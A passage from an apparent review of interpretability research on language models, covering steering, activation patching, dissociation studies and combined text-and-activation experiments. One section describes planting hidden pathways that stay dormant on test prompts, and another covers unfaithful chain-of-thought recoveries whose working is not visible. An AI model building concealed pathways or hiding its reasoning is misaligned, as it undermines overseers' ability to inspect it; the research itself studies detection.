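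The labels are less certain. Four of the eight documented backups behave much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so these three did not seem to be taking over from anything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with those from a corrupted prompt, whereas Gong and colleagues set them to zero. Whether a head counts as a backup may therefore depend partly on how the experimenter removes the name movers.

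### States that no prompt can produce

Instead of replacing an activation, an experimenter can add a vector to it at every position, which is called steering. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt could produce the same internal state. In April 2026 they proved that almost surely none can. If $\tilde r_i$ is the steered activation at position $i$ of one prompt, and $r'_k$ is the ordinary activation at position $k$ of another, then

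$$P(\tilde r_i = r'_k) = 0$$

A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and they can produce only finitely many activations at a given layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space. If one is shifted by a vector that wasn't chosen to move it onto another, the probability that it lands exactly on another is zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability of a match in any pair is also zero.

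The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The network's activation functions are smooth in a strict sense (real-analytic). Common functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.
- The weights start from random values drawn from a continuous distribution, and training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent. "Almost surely" refers to this random draw.
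- The steering vector is either random or a difference of averages over at least two prompts each. Someone could construct a vector that makes the two states match at one position, but they would almost surely differ at the next.
- Numbers have unlimited precision. Real hardware rounds them, and the proof does not cover this.

The theorem also concerns only exact equality. Changing a state in the millionth decimal place is enough to move it outside the set of reachable states, so the theorem does not show that a steered state is unusual in any way that matters. It does not rule out a prompt that produces the same output through different activations.

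Experiments by Mishra and colleagues suggest that the gap can be large in practice. They used an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in three small models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time because no token came close to matching.

The main strength of internal interventions is that they can test states that no input text would produce. For example, an experimenter can change the activations at the full stop while leaving 23 and 19 in the question.

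Intervening on activations may put the model in a state it never enters normally. The intervention can then change the model's behaviour without showing how the model usually produces that behaviour. Patching is less prone to this problem than steering, because the vector it copies comes from a run on a real prompt. But it inserts that vector into a run on a different prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally.

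### The right answer by the wrong route

Unnatural activations matter most when they produce the expected answer, because the experimenter then has no obvious reason to doubt the result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and mentions experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15. Leaving the natural range can be harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that ordinary text never uses.

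Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether it is possible to tell when an intervention succeeds by activating a hidden pathway. They planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. After a successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them.

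Measuring how far an altered activation lies from ordinary ones did not reveal which successful interventions relied on a planted pathway. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Two standard distance measures identified the interventions that relied on the planted pathway with an ROC-AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46. If anything, these interventions tended to involve activations closer to ordinary ones.

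Liu and Chen had more success with a check on the later layers. They reran the intervention while holding each later neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, so it can miss such cases.

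The risk was greatest for interventions that a search had optimised to produce a particular answer. In the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of the kind that the check detects well, 81 to 100 per cent of one such search's successes relied mainly on them. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on out-of-range activity, but about 30 per cent did in one test of Qwen2.5-7B. That test barred the search from the direction most likely to carry the genuine signal, which makes a wrong route more likely. Wrong routes are therefore probably uncommon in routine experiments, but an optimised intervention needs a check of the later layers before anyone treats it as evidence of the normal mechanism.

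### What an intervention supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to match claims to evidence. Evidence from one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher one. The table applies the hierarchy to the state at the full stop.

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
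|---|---|---|
| Association | Can one read the total from this state? | A trained probe |
| Intervention | Does changing this state change the output, on average over a set of prompts? | Patching or ablation |
| Counterfactual | On this particular prompt, would the model have written something else if the state had been different? | The same run with only that state changed, and a rule for what else stays fixed |

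Deleting a sentence is also an intervention, but on the text rather than on this state.

Intervening on an activation can show that changing it in a particular way changes the output under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues list several stronger claims that this evidence does not justify. If a patch restores the right answer, the patched component was enough to do so in that run, but it may not be necessary, and other components might do the same. The effect may not carry over to new kinds of prompt. If adding a vector makes a model more honest, the experimenter has found a way to control honesty, but not necessarily the variable the model uses to represent it. The vector may mix several concepts or work by a route that the model does not normally use.

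Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often researchers overstate such results. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, papers often used the verb "encodes" or the phrase "the circuit" to describe patching results. This pilot study relied on the usual meaning of such words, so some of the mismatch may be a matter of convention.

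Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest ones. An experimenter can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what it writes, which is impossible with a patient's brain. As they point out, the difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. In the invented example with the backup, removing the main head causes a drop of 0.5 if the backup can respond and 3.0 if it can't. Both numbers correctly describe what would have happened without the main head, so anyone making a claim about its importance has to specify whether the backup could respond.

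## Checking dissociations claimed in language models

Some researchers have claimed dissociations in language models after editing a model's input text, and others after damaging the network. The tests neuropsychologists use for patients can help judge both kinds of claim, although editing the text provides much less evidence about separate components.

### Recovering with and without an explanation

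Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, used edited text to argue that models have distinct mechanisms for two kinds of recovery. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of mathematics word problems. For each model and set, they sampled 300 problems that the model had solved with valid reasoning. They changed a number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In the library solution, this would mean changing the 42 to 43 and cutting everything after it. After they discarded unsuitable edits, each condition had 196 to 295 problems per set.

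When the final answer was still correct, trained students labelled the recovery by hand. Yee and colleagues describe a recovery as faithful if the model identifies the error and unfaithful if it does not, but their labelling rules also counted a recovery as faithful if, without mentioning an error, the model redid the calculation or wrote the right number straight after the wrong one. A recovery was labelled unfaithful if the right number appeared with no visible source or the model first wrote something incoherent. "Faithful" therefore means roughly that a reader can see how the model replaced the wrong number.

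The researchers first varied the size of the error by adding either 1 or 101 to the correct number. They then tried to make the models expect errors, either by replacing ten earlier non-digit characters at random or by telling the models to notice and fix any mistakes. The table gives simple averages over the four sets, as percentages of all responses. F stands for faithful recoveries and U for unfaithful ones.

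| Condition | GPT-4 F | GPT-4 U | Claude F | Claude U | Llama F | Llama U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 1 | 55 | 21 | 3 | 61 | 4 | 44 |
| Error of 101 | 87 | 10 | 2 | 87 | 16 | 73 |
| Ordinary error (up to 3) | 57 | 20 | 3 | 65 | 4 | 56 |
| Ordinary error, ten wrong characters | 71 | 15 | 1 | 98 | 3 | 65 |
| Ordinary error, told to fix mistakes | 64 | 18 | 15 | 60 | 8 | 50 |

A third experiment, run only on GPT-4, varied the evidence for the right number. In a copying error, the right number had already appeared in the question or the reasoning. In a calculation error, the wrong number replaced the first occurrence of a newly calculated value. In a propagated error, the wrong number appeared twice, which made it look more credible.

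| Error | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 66 | 31 |
| Calculation | 57 | 20 |
| Propagated | 17 | 25 |

### Whether the recoveries need two mechanisms

Yee and colleagues tested whether each change affected the two rates differently, and in most cases it did. This is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because two measures of one process can respond differently to the same change. For example, Claude's faithful rate started at 3 per cent, so it could hardly fall.

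The direction of the effects also varied between models. Larger errors raised the faithful rate and lowered the unfaithful rate in GPT-4, did roughly the opposite in Claude, and raised both in Llama. The wrong characters made GPT-4 recover faithfully more often, but mainly affected unfaithful recoveries in the other two models. Only the instruction to fix mistakes moved the rates in the same directions in all three, and the difference between its two effects was not significant for GPT-4. Yee and colleagues write that whatever raised one rate lowered the other, but large errors in Llama and copying errors in GPT-4 did not follow this pattern.

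GPT-4's response to large errors looks like the strong pattern, since it did better on one measure and worse on the other, but the two rates are shares of the same responses. If 87 per cent of responses are faithful recoveries, at most 13 per cent can be unfaithful ones. HM and KF's scores did not limit each other in this way, because repeating more digits does not use up chances to learn word pairs.

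The results contain reversed associations, although Yee and colleagues did not test for them. In Llama, both rates rose with the size of the error, but the instruction to fix mistakes raised the faithful rate and lowered the unfaithful one. In GPT-4, both rates were higher for copying errors than for calculation errors, but they moved in opposite directions when the error grew. Each rate comes from more than 900 responses, and chance would not easily produce any of these differences. Claude shows no reversed association, because its rates always moved in opposite directions. A single process is therefore unlikely to explain the results for GPT-4 and Llama, provided that strengthening the process doesn't first raise a rate and then lower it.

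The two processes need not be two ways of recovering, however. Let $r$ be the share of responses in which the model recovers, and $c$ the share of recoveries in which the correction is visible. Then

$$\text{faithful} = r\,c \qquad\qquad \text{unfaithful} = r\,(1-c)$$

GPT-4 recovered from 97 per cent of both copying errors and large errors, but its correction was visible in 68 per cent of the recoveries from copying errors and 90 per cent of those from large ones. So how often a model shows its corrections can differ between types of error even when how often it makes them does not. Two recovery mechanisms could explain these results, but so could a single mechanism that finds the right number every time, with something else influencing whether the model writes out the working.

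The strangest result is that the wrong characters raised Claude's overall recovery rate from 68 to 99 per cent, even though they contained no information about the right number. Claude almost always recovered without a visible correction. Perhaps it stopped relying on the damaged text and worked the problem out again. Models in the prefill study similarly often returned to their usual answer without identifying the inserted text as foreign.

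### Why edited text resembles an experiment on healthy people

Yee and colleagues present their method as the dissociation method of psychology and neuroscience, and cite Shallice's book on patients with brain damage, but they damaged nothing in the models. A closer comparison is an experiment in which healthy students finish a worked solution that contains a wrong number. Some would point out the mistake, and others would write the right number without comment. If a warning led more students to point out the mistake, that would not be a reason to conclude that the two responses depend on different parts of the brain.

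Subtractivity and universality matter a great deal in studies of patients but hardly at all in experiments with edited text, because one undamaged network can go through every condition. But to link each effect to a process, the experimenter has to assume that each edit changes only one process, an assumption that Dunn and Kirsner rejected. For example, an instruction to fix mistakes could easily change how carefully a model checks numbers, how much working it writes and how readily it contradicts itself.

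Experiments on healthy people or with edited text can still show that more than one thing varies, but not that one process could be removed without removing the other. For the library sum, the experimenter could at least keep the two scores from competing by measuring the final answer in one set of runs and asking in another whether the solution contains an error.

Later work confirms that models differ in how they respond to corrupted reasoning, but not that they have two recovery mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step, deleted all later steps and measured the change in the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer. On one of the sets of word problems that Yee and colleagues had used, the lead shrank by more than 96 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. On logic problems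 it shrank by 84 per cent in Llama and 21 per cent in DeepSeek, but grew by about half in Gemma 2 9B, which answered 99 per cent of the intact problems correctly. Ye and colleagues suggest that Gemma already had the answer and that the reasoning distracted it. Deleting the later steps may explain part of each of these changes. It also left the models no room to write a repair, so Ye and colleagues could not compare kinds of recovery. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested had that room and usually recovered.

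Ye and colleagues also describe a dissociation between what Gemma represents and what it can do. Trained probes read the depth of nested brackets from its activations with 82 per cent accuracy, yet Gemma solved none of the bracket problems. This is a single dissociation between tasks of unequal difficulty, since closing the brackets correctly takes more than reading the current depth.

### Disturbing the neurons for one kind of task

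Studies that damage the model can test separateness more directly. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether tasks that rely on different networks in the human brain also rely on different neurons in language models. A neuron here is one unit in a feedforward network. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Eight tasks tested language (mostly grammar), 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats), and nine tested social reasoning (such as how a person feels).

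Every problem had an alternative version with a different answer. For example, the alternative to "132 − 129 =" was "130 − 129 =". Patching each neuron separately would take too long, so Han and colleagues estimated its effect:

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the scores of the two answers. The derivative measures how much this difference changes when the activation changes slightly. A neuron gets a high attribution if it responds to the change in the problem and the output is sensitive to the neuron's activation.

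For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They then ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of the new problem. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Its neurons disturbed, its other tasks tested | Its neurons disturbed, other domains tested | Other domains' neurons disturbed, its tasks tested |
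|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

On average, language and physical reasoning show the strong pattern. Language tasks lost 20.4 points when the disturbed neurons came from another language task, but only 0.4 when they came from another domain. Physical tasks lost 16.0 points when the neurons came from another physical task and 4.2 when they came from another domain. For social reasoning, neither comparison with the other domains was significant.

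Han and colleagues also give an example of free writing. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat ages a rubber band, this time setting 5 per cent of the neurons to zero. With the language neurons set to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. With the physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, it wrote grammatically but drew wrong conclusions. This is only one question, but it shows both deficits in the same task.

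Unequal difficulty is not an obvious explanation, because average accuracy before the damage was between 81 and 85 per cent in every domain, and the researchers used only problems that the model answered correctly in both versions. Similar wording is harder to rule out, because tasks within a domain often look alike. Seven of the nine physical tasks, for example, used the same template with two worked examples. When Han and colleagues grouped tasks by shared neurons, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping them by text similarity scored at most 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after they controlled for text similarity, but much less strongly when they compared whole sentences than when they compared words.

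The drops also depended on how the researchers disturbed the neurons. Inserting activations from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, using average activations instead reduced the drop from 19.6 to 6.2 points on language tasks and from 14.9 to 1.8 on physical tasks. Damage within a domain still did more harm than damage across domains, but most of the original effect apparently came from false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Self-repair may also have hidden part of the loss.

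The boundaries between the domains are not sharp either. When Han and colleagues disturbed the top 5 per cent of neurons in the same model instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the drop within domains grew from 18.3 to 43.0 points and the drop across domains from 2.0 to 16.6.

### Separate directions in the same neurons

Two functions can share every neuron and still be separable. Suppose one neuron's activation is $a + b$ and another's is $a - b$, and one task needs only $a$ while another needs only $b$. Removing either neuron disturbs both tasks. But half the sum of the two activations is $a$, so an experimenter can remove $a$ and leave $b$ intact.

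Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for such combinations. They multiply the activation vector $h$ by a learned matrix $Q$ and split the result into three blocks, one for each task and one for everything else. Each block corresponds to a subspace, a set of directions in activation space. To remove a block, they set it to zero and multiply by $Q^{-1}$ to get back to activations. $Q$ can be restricted to reordering neurons or to rotating the space, or it can be any invertible matrix within limits.

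They measure success with a double dissociation index. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the drops in accuracy on the two tasks when the experimenter removes each task's own block, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the drops when the experimenter removes the other task's block. The index is the smaller of the first two minus the larger of the last two, or zero if that is negative:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(d_1, d_2) - \max(e_1, e_2)\big)$$

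Suppose removing the first block lowers the score on Task I by 40 points and on Task II by 5, while removing the second lowers the score on Task II by 30 and on Task I by 10. The index is then 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A positive index implies the strong pattern, because each task's score must fall more under its own ablation than under the other one.

The ablations in this study used 256-unit recurrent networks, an older design that processes its input one step at a time. Saha and colleagues trained some of these networks on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, the index for two unrelated tasks was 0.00 with single-unit selection, 0.37 with rotation and 0.47 with a general matrix. The index never rose above about 0.05 for pairs of tasks that shared computations, so the method does not separate every pair.

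The controls are unusually good. In ten other networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the learned matrices had an average index of 0.261. The average was 0.001 for random matrices that stretched the space by the same amounts, and 0.010 for matrices learned from shuffled labels.

The evidence about language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues report in their abstract that syntax and meaning dissociate under ablation, but in language models they only tested which sentences lay close together in each subspace. In one model, the meaning subspace found a sentence's grammatical match only 6 per cent as often as the syntax subspace did. The syntax subspace found paraphrases about a third as often as the meaning subspace did. This shows that the two kinds of information can be read from different directions, but not that the model uses them separately. The difference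 matters because, in the motion and colour networks, single directions predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.77, yet removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The researchers name behavioural tests of the subspaces in vision and language models as a next step.

### Lesions that produce symptoms of aphasia

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged each part of the network in turn and recorded what went wrong, rather than selecting neurons for a function. Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage. Roll and colleagues used five models from three families, each with about 1 billion parameters. In one layer at a time, they set 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the weights in one matrix to zero. They damaged seven matrices, four in attention and three in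 the feedforward network. Another language model then checked the outputs for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or repeated phrases.

The study covers 112,426 outputs, but these come from 2,528 lesions and include repeats. The main analyses use 44,527. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 per cent of outputs after feedforward damage and 56.8 per cent after attention damage. Feedforward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage more often affected fluency and the form of words. The results resemble the strong pattern because each kind of damage had a greater effect than the other on some symptoms.

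But the differences are small. The largest that Roll and colleagues list for a single symptom is 2.2 percentage points, for "unclear meaning". The distance between the two full symptom profiles was 3.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.5 to 5.7. It rose to 8.1 when they removed a matrix completely. Neither kind of damage spared a function the way HM's operation spared his digit span.

Severity probably does not explain the difference, because the profiles still differed when Roll and colleagues compared lesions with similar numbers of symptoms. The direction of the difference matched the overall average in all three model families and for 18 of the 20 prompts. However, damage to a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable symptoms, so the results may not carry over directly to larger models.

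The problems also varied with depth, with damage to early layers causing more problems with grammar and meaning, and damage to later middle layers causing more with fluency and the form of words. This fits one finding by Han and colleagues, that early layers contain language neurons but hardly any neurons for the other domains.

Roll and colleagues also scored 6,000 texts by people, 5,000 by people with aphasia. Some lesions resembled some types of aphasia more than others, but the mix and number of symptoms were very different. The lesion that best matches Broca's aphasia, for instance, may still match it poorly, so the match does not show that the model has a counterpart of the damaged brain area.

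### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, compared the parts of a network that are enough to perform each task. Five of their tasks were formal, such as choosing "is" or "are", and five were functional, such as naming a country's capital. They used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

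For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feedforward layers. To test one, they ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced the activations passing along all other connections with those from a corrupted prompt. They added connections in order of estimated importance until the circuit preserved 85 per cent of the model's performance. On average, circuits contained between 0.4 and 4.75 per cent of the connections.

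The researchers measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs. If grammar had a single component of its own, formal tasks should overlap far more with each other than with functional ones. When the researchers grouped similar circuits, the groups did not follow the formal-functional division either. Three formal tasks joined a functional task about dates before they joined the other formal tasks.

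Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they used one task's circuit to perform another task. Both formal and functional circuits did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type.

### Comparing the controls

The table covers the same questions for studies of edited text and studies of the network's internals. The control for a lesion is other damage of similar size, and the control for an edit is a change that should not matter.

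| Study | Strong pattern | Difficulty | Control | Across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | In some comparisons, but the rates compete | Same problems, or matched types | No harmless edit | Directions differ |
| Ye and colleagues | Not tested | Problems solved correctly | Paraphrased steps | One model reversed on logic |
| Han and colleagues | Yes, except for social reasoning | Similar accuracy | Neurons from other domains | Similar in six models |
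| Saha and colleagues | Yes, but only in recurrent networks | Similar accuracy | Random and shuffled matrices | Ten networks on one task |
| Roll and colleagues | Resembles it, with small differences | Matched number of symptoms | Shuffled component labels | Similar in three families |
| Hanna and colleagues | Not tested | Circuits keep 85 per cent of performance | Random circuits | Averages over five models |

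Han and colleagues do not report removing random neurons, but removing neurons selected for other domains is arguably a better control. Those neurons are equal in number, and the same procedure selected them because they matter for some task. Removing random neurons may do little harm because few of them matter for anything.

In an earlier study, AlKhamissi and colleagues identified a supposed language network by picking the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Setting these neurons to zero harmed performance. Hanna and colleagues object, in the 2025 version of their paper, that this procedure tends to pick neurons with unusually large activations, sometimes 20 times those of others in the same layer. Even rounding such neurons' values can ruin a model. A random set would contain few of them, so removing it would look harmless by comparison. The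 control neurons should therefore match the selected ones in activation size as well as number.

### Why neurons separate tasks that circuits do not

Han and colleagues find an average neuron overlap of 9.9 per cent between language tasks, but only 1.0 per cent between language tasks and other tasks. Hanna and colleagues find almost no such difference in overlap between their circuits. Both studies measure overlap in the same way and include subject–verb agreement and invented plurals.

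The findings probably conflict partly because the studies count different things. Hanna and colleagues treat a whole feedforward layer as one unit, although such a layer has tens of thousands of neurons in the models that Han and colleagues used. Two tasks that depend on different neurons in the same layer can therefore share a connection.

The difference between overlap within domains and across them also depends on how many parts the researchers select. Over all domains, Han and colleagues found an overlap of 12.9 per cent within domains and 3.0 per cent across them, a ratio of 4.3, when they selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. With the top 5 per cent, the figures were 14.1 and 10.2, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio for circuits, which also include many less important connections, is about the same (0.15 to 0.11).

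Circuits of different sizes cannot overlap much by this measure either. If the circuit for gendered pronouns contains 0.40 per cent of the connections and the one for naming categories contains 4.75 per cent, their overlap cannot exceed

$$\frac{0.40}{4.75} \approx 0.08$$

even if the larger circuit contains the whole of the smaller one. Both are formal tasks, so this limit can hide a shared mechanism. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by selecting the same number of neurons for every task.

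However, the choice of tasks may exaggerate the separation. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these", and many of the formal tasks are similar sums written in figures or words. Similar tasks like these raise the average overlap within a domain without showing that the domain as a whole has its own neurons.

Model size is a less likely explanation. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis of shared neurons on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and failed nearly all the reasoning tasks. It did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another, but it still separated language from the rest. If a model this small shows that division, the models Hanna and colleagues used should have been large enough to show it too.

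The overlap of 12.9 per cent is modest even within a domain. If the sets are of equal size, two tasks from the same domain share about 23 per cent of their top neurons, compared with about 6 per cent for tasks from different domains. The results of both studies are therefore compatible with models having many small mechanisms, which they combine differently for related tasks. Hanna and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why the circuit for one formal task can perform another despite sharing few connections with that task's own circuit. The model may have several mechanisms that can do the same job, only some of which it normally uses for a given task. One could test this by disabling the circuit for one formal task and checking whether the mechanisms for another then perform it.

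## Using text deletion and activation interventions on the same model

Editing a model's text shows what the model can restore, and intervening on its activations tests explanations of how it does so. An experimenter who does both can use one result to interpret the other. Few studies have combined the two methods, and in some of them the intervention results ruled out an explanation that the text results alone would have supported.

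### Repairing damaged number sequences

Garg and Beck tried to trace recovery from damaged text through the network. They trained two small attention-only transformers, one with 4 layers and the other with 10, with eight heads in each. They used about 39,000 intact training sequences of 150 numbers, which rose by a fixed step, fell by a fixed step, alternately rose and fell, or rose by a step that grew by one each time. In new sequences of 40 to 140 numbers, they replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the numbers with zeros, wrong numbers from the sequence's own range, or numbers from outside it, but never changed the last number.

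They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. At rates from 10 to 100 per cent, they deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambled the letters inside words, or inserted irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim." They did not alter the answer choices or the answers within the passages.

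Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. In the language models, deleting and replacing words generally did the most harm, and irrelevant sentences did the least. The 10-layer model predicted the next number correctly 94.9 per cent of the time with 10 per cent zeros, 67.0 per cent with 30 per cent zeros and 22.6 per cent with 50 per cent zeros.

These scores alone do not show that the model repairs anything. For three of the four kinds of sequence, a model that has recognised the kind can work out the next number from the last two alone. The last number was always intact, so this shortcut would work whenever the second-to-last number was intact too, which is about 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time at those rates. The first two figures are close to the model's actual scores.

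### What Garg and Beck found by intervening

Garg and Beck patched activations from the intact sequence into a run on the damaged one and measured how much the score of the correct number changed. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, patching a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of patching an intact one. By layers 3 and 4, patching intact positions had the larger effect. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed the same progression, at depths that varied with the task.

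Part of this pattern follows from the transformer architecture. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the damaged positions, and after the last layer, only the final position can affect the next token. So the effect must move from the damaged positions to the final one within the layers. The more informative finding is that it also passes through other intact positions, since the shift remained when Garg and Beck left out the final position.

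Patching also shows where the damage affects the output, which may not be where the network counteracts it. The researchers measured the absolute size of the change, so their results do not distinguish patches that helped the correct number from patches that hurt it. None of the patching involved deleted text. Deletion shifts later words to new positions, so the researchers could patch the language models only after replacing words or scrambling letters.

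The researchers also removed heads from one layer at a time by making them attend equally to every available position. When they did this to all eight heads in a layer, accuracy averaged over the ten layers was 95.3, 65.0 and 22.5 per cent at the three rates of damage, almost the same as before. This average could hide the effect of one important layer, but probably not of one the model couldn't work without. If changing one layer had reduced accuracy to zero at the lowest rate of damage, and changing the other nine had made no difference, the average would have been 85.4 per cent. The experiment doesn't rule out that heads in different layers compensate for each other, because the researchers changed only one layer at a time.

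### What Garg and Beck found by correlation

The evidence about why some repairs fail is mostly correlational. In the 10-layer model, Garg and Beck compared the final-position activations from the damaged and intact sequences. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed around 0.95 when the model recovered and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. Among sequences with the same rate of damage, this similarity predicted recovery with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. This is unsurprising in the last layer, because the vector there determines the answer.

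For the language models, a probe trained to predict failure from the activation at the end of the damaged prompt after the first layer had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.78. The 10 per cent of prompts it rated most likely to fail included 16 to 33 per cent of all failures, depending on the model. The probe could provide a useful warning because it needs no intact copy of the text and can be applied before the model has written anything. But the ROC-AUC pools all rates of damage, so the probe may partly be measuring how damaged the prompt is. The result does not show that the first layer determines whether the model will recover, or that later layers use the same information as the probe.

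Garg and Beck combined the two kinds of evidence in one analysis. They took the difference between the damaged and intact activations at the final position, added a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of it to the intact run, and compared the change in output with a linear prediction. When they added the whole difference, the prediction error in the small models was up to six to eight times as large for failed sequences as for repaired ones. Although adding the difference is an intervention, the contrast between failed and repaired sequences is a correlation. The gap in error grew as they added more of the difference, which Garg and Beck take as evidence that failures are not just cases with larger activation differences. But larger differences could also make the gap grow, because they move the activation further from where a linear approximation is accurate.

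They also trained the 10-layer model further on damaged sequences. After training with half the numbers damaged, the model's accuracy fell to one half at 90 per cent damage, up from 40 per cent before the training, and it still got 99.7 per cent of intact sequences right. Its responses to damage also became closer to a straight line. The experiment shows that the training improved recovery, but not that the straighter responses caused the improvement.

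### Comparing resampling with blocked attention

A sentence in a long solution may affect a later one directly, or indirectly by changing what the model writes in between. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tried to separate these effects using DeepSeek's R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

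The text-based measure uses the same kind of resampling as the later study by Macar and colleagues. It compares how often a later sentence, or one close in meaning, appears when an earlier sentence is kept and when it is replaced with a different one. The difference is the earlier sentence's effect on the later one. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, for example, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

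For the internal measure, Bogdan and colleagues kept the original solution, blocked all attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed in each later sentence. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20 (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, it was 0.34. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, given the random variation in resampling and the fact that the methods measure partly different things, but it is too weak for one method to replace the other. Some of the agreement may come from distance alone, since a sentence probably affects its neighbours most by either measure.

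Preventing every later token from attending to a sentence, in every layer, has the same effect on those tokens as deleting the sentence, leaving the other tokens at their original positions and processing the text again. The deletion measure differs from the attention measure in letting the model rewrite what follows instead of holding it fixed. Neither measure identifies an activation that carries the sentence's content.

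In their main example, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary. Resampling identifies sentence 13 as the turning point, where the model starts converting the number to decimal and its chance of a correct answer rises sharply. Blocking attention shows which later sentences draw on the model's earlier doubt. The method links sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the 20, to sentence 43, where it notices that 20 and 19 disagree, and to sentence 66, where it explains the mistake.

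Bogdan and colleagues also removed attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. Removing 512 of these, over a quarter of the heads in the model, reduced accuracy from 64.1 to 27.7 per cent. Removing 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37.3 per cent. The selected heads therefore seem to matter more than others, but such heavy damage provides little evidence about what they do.

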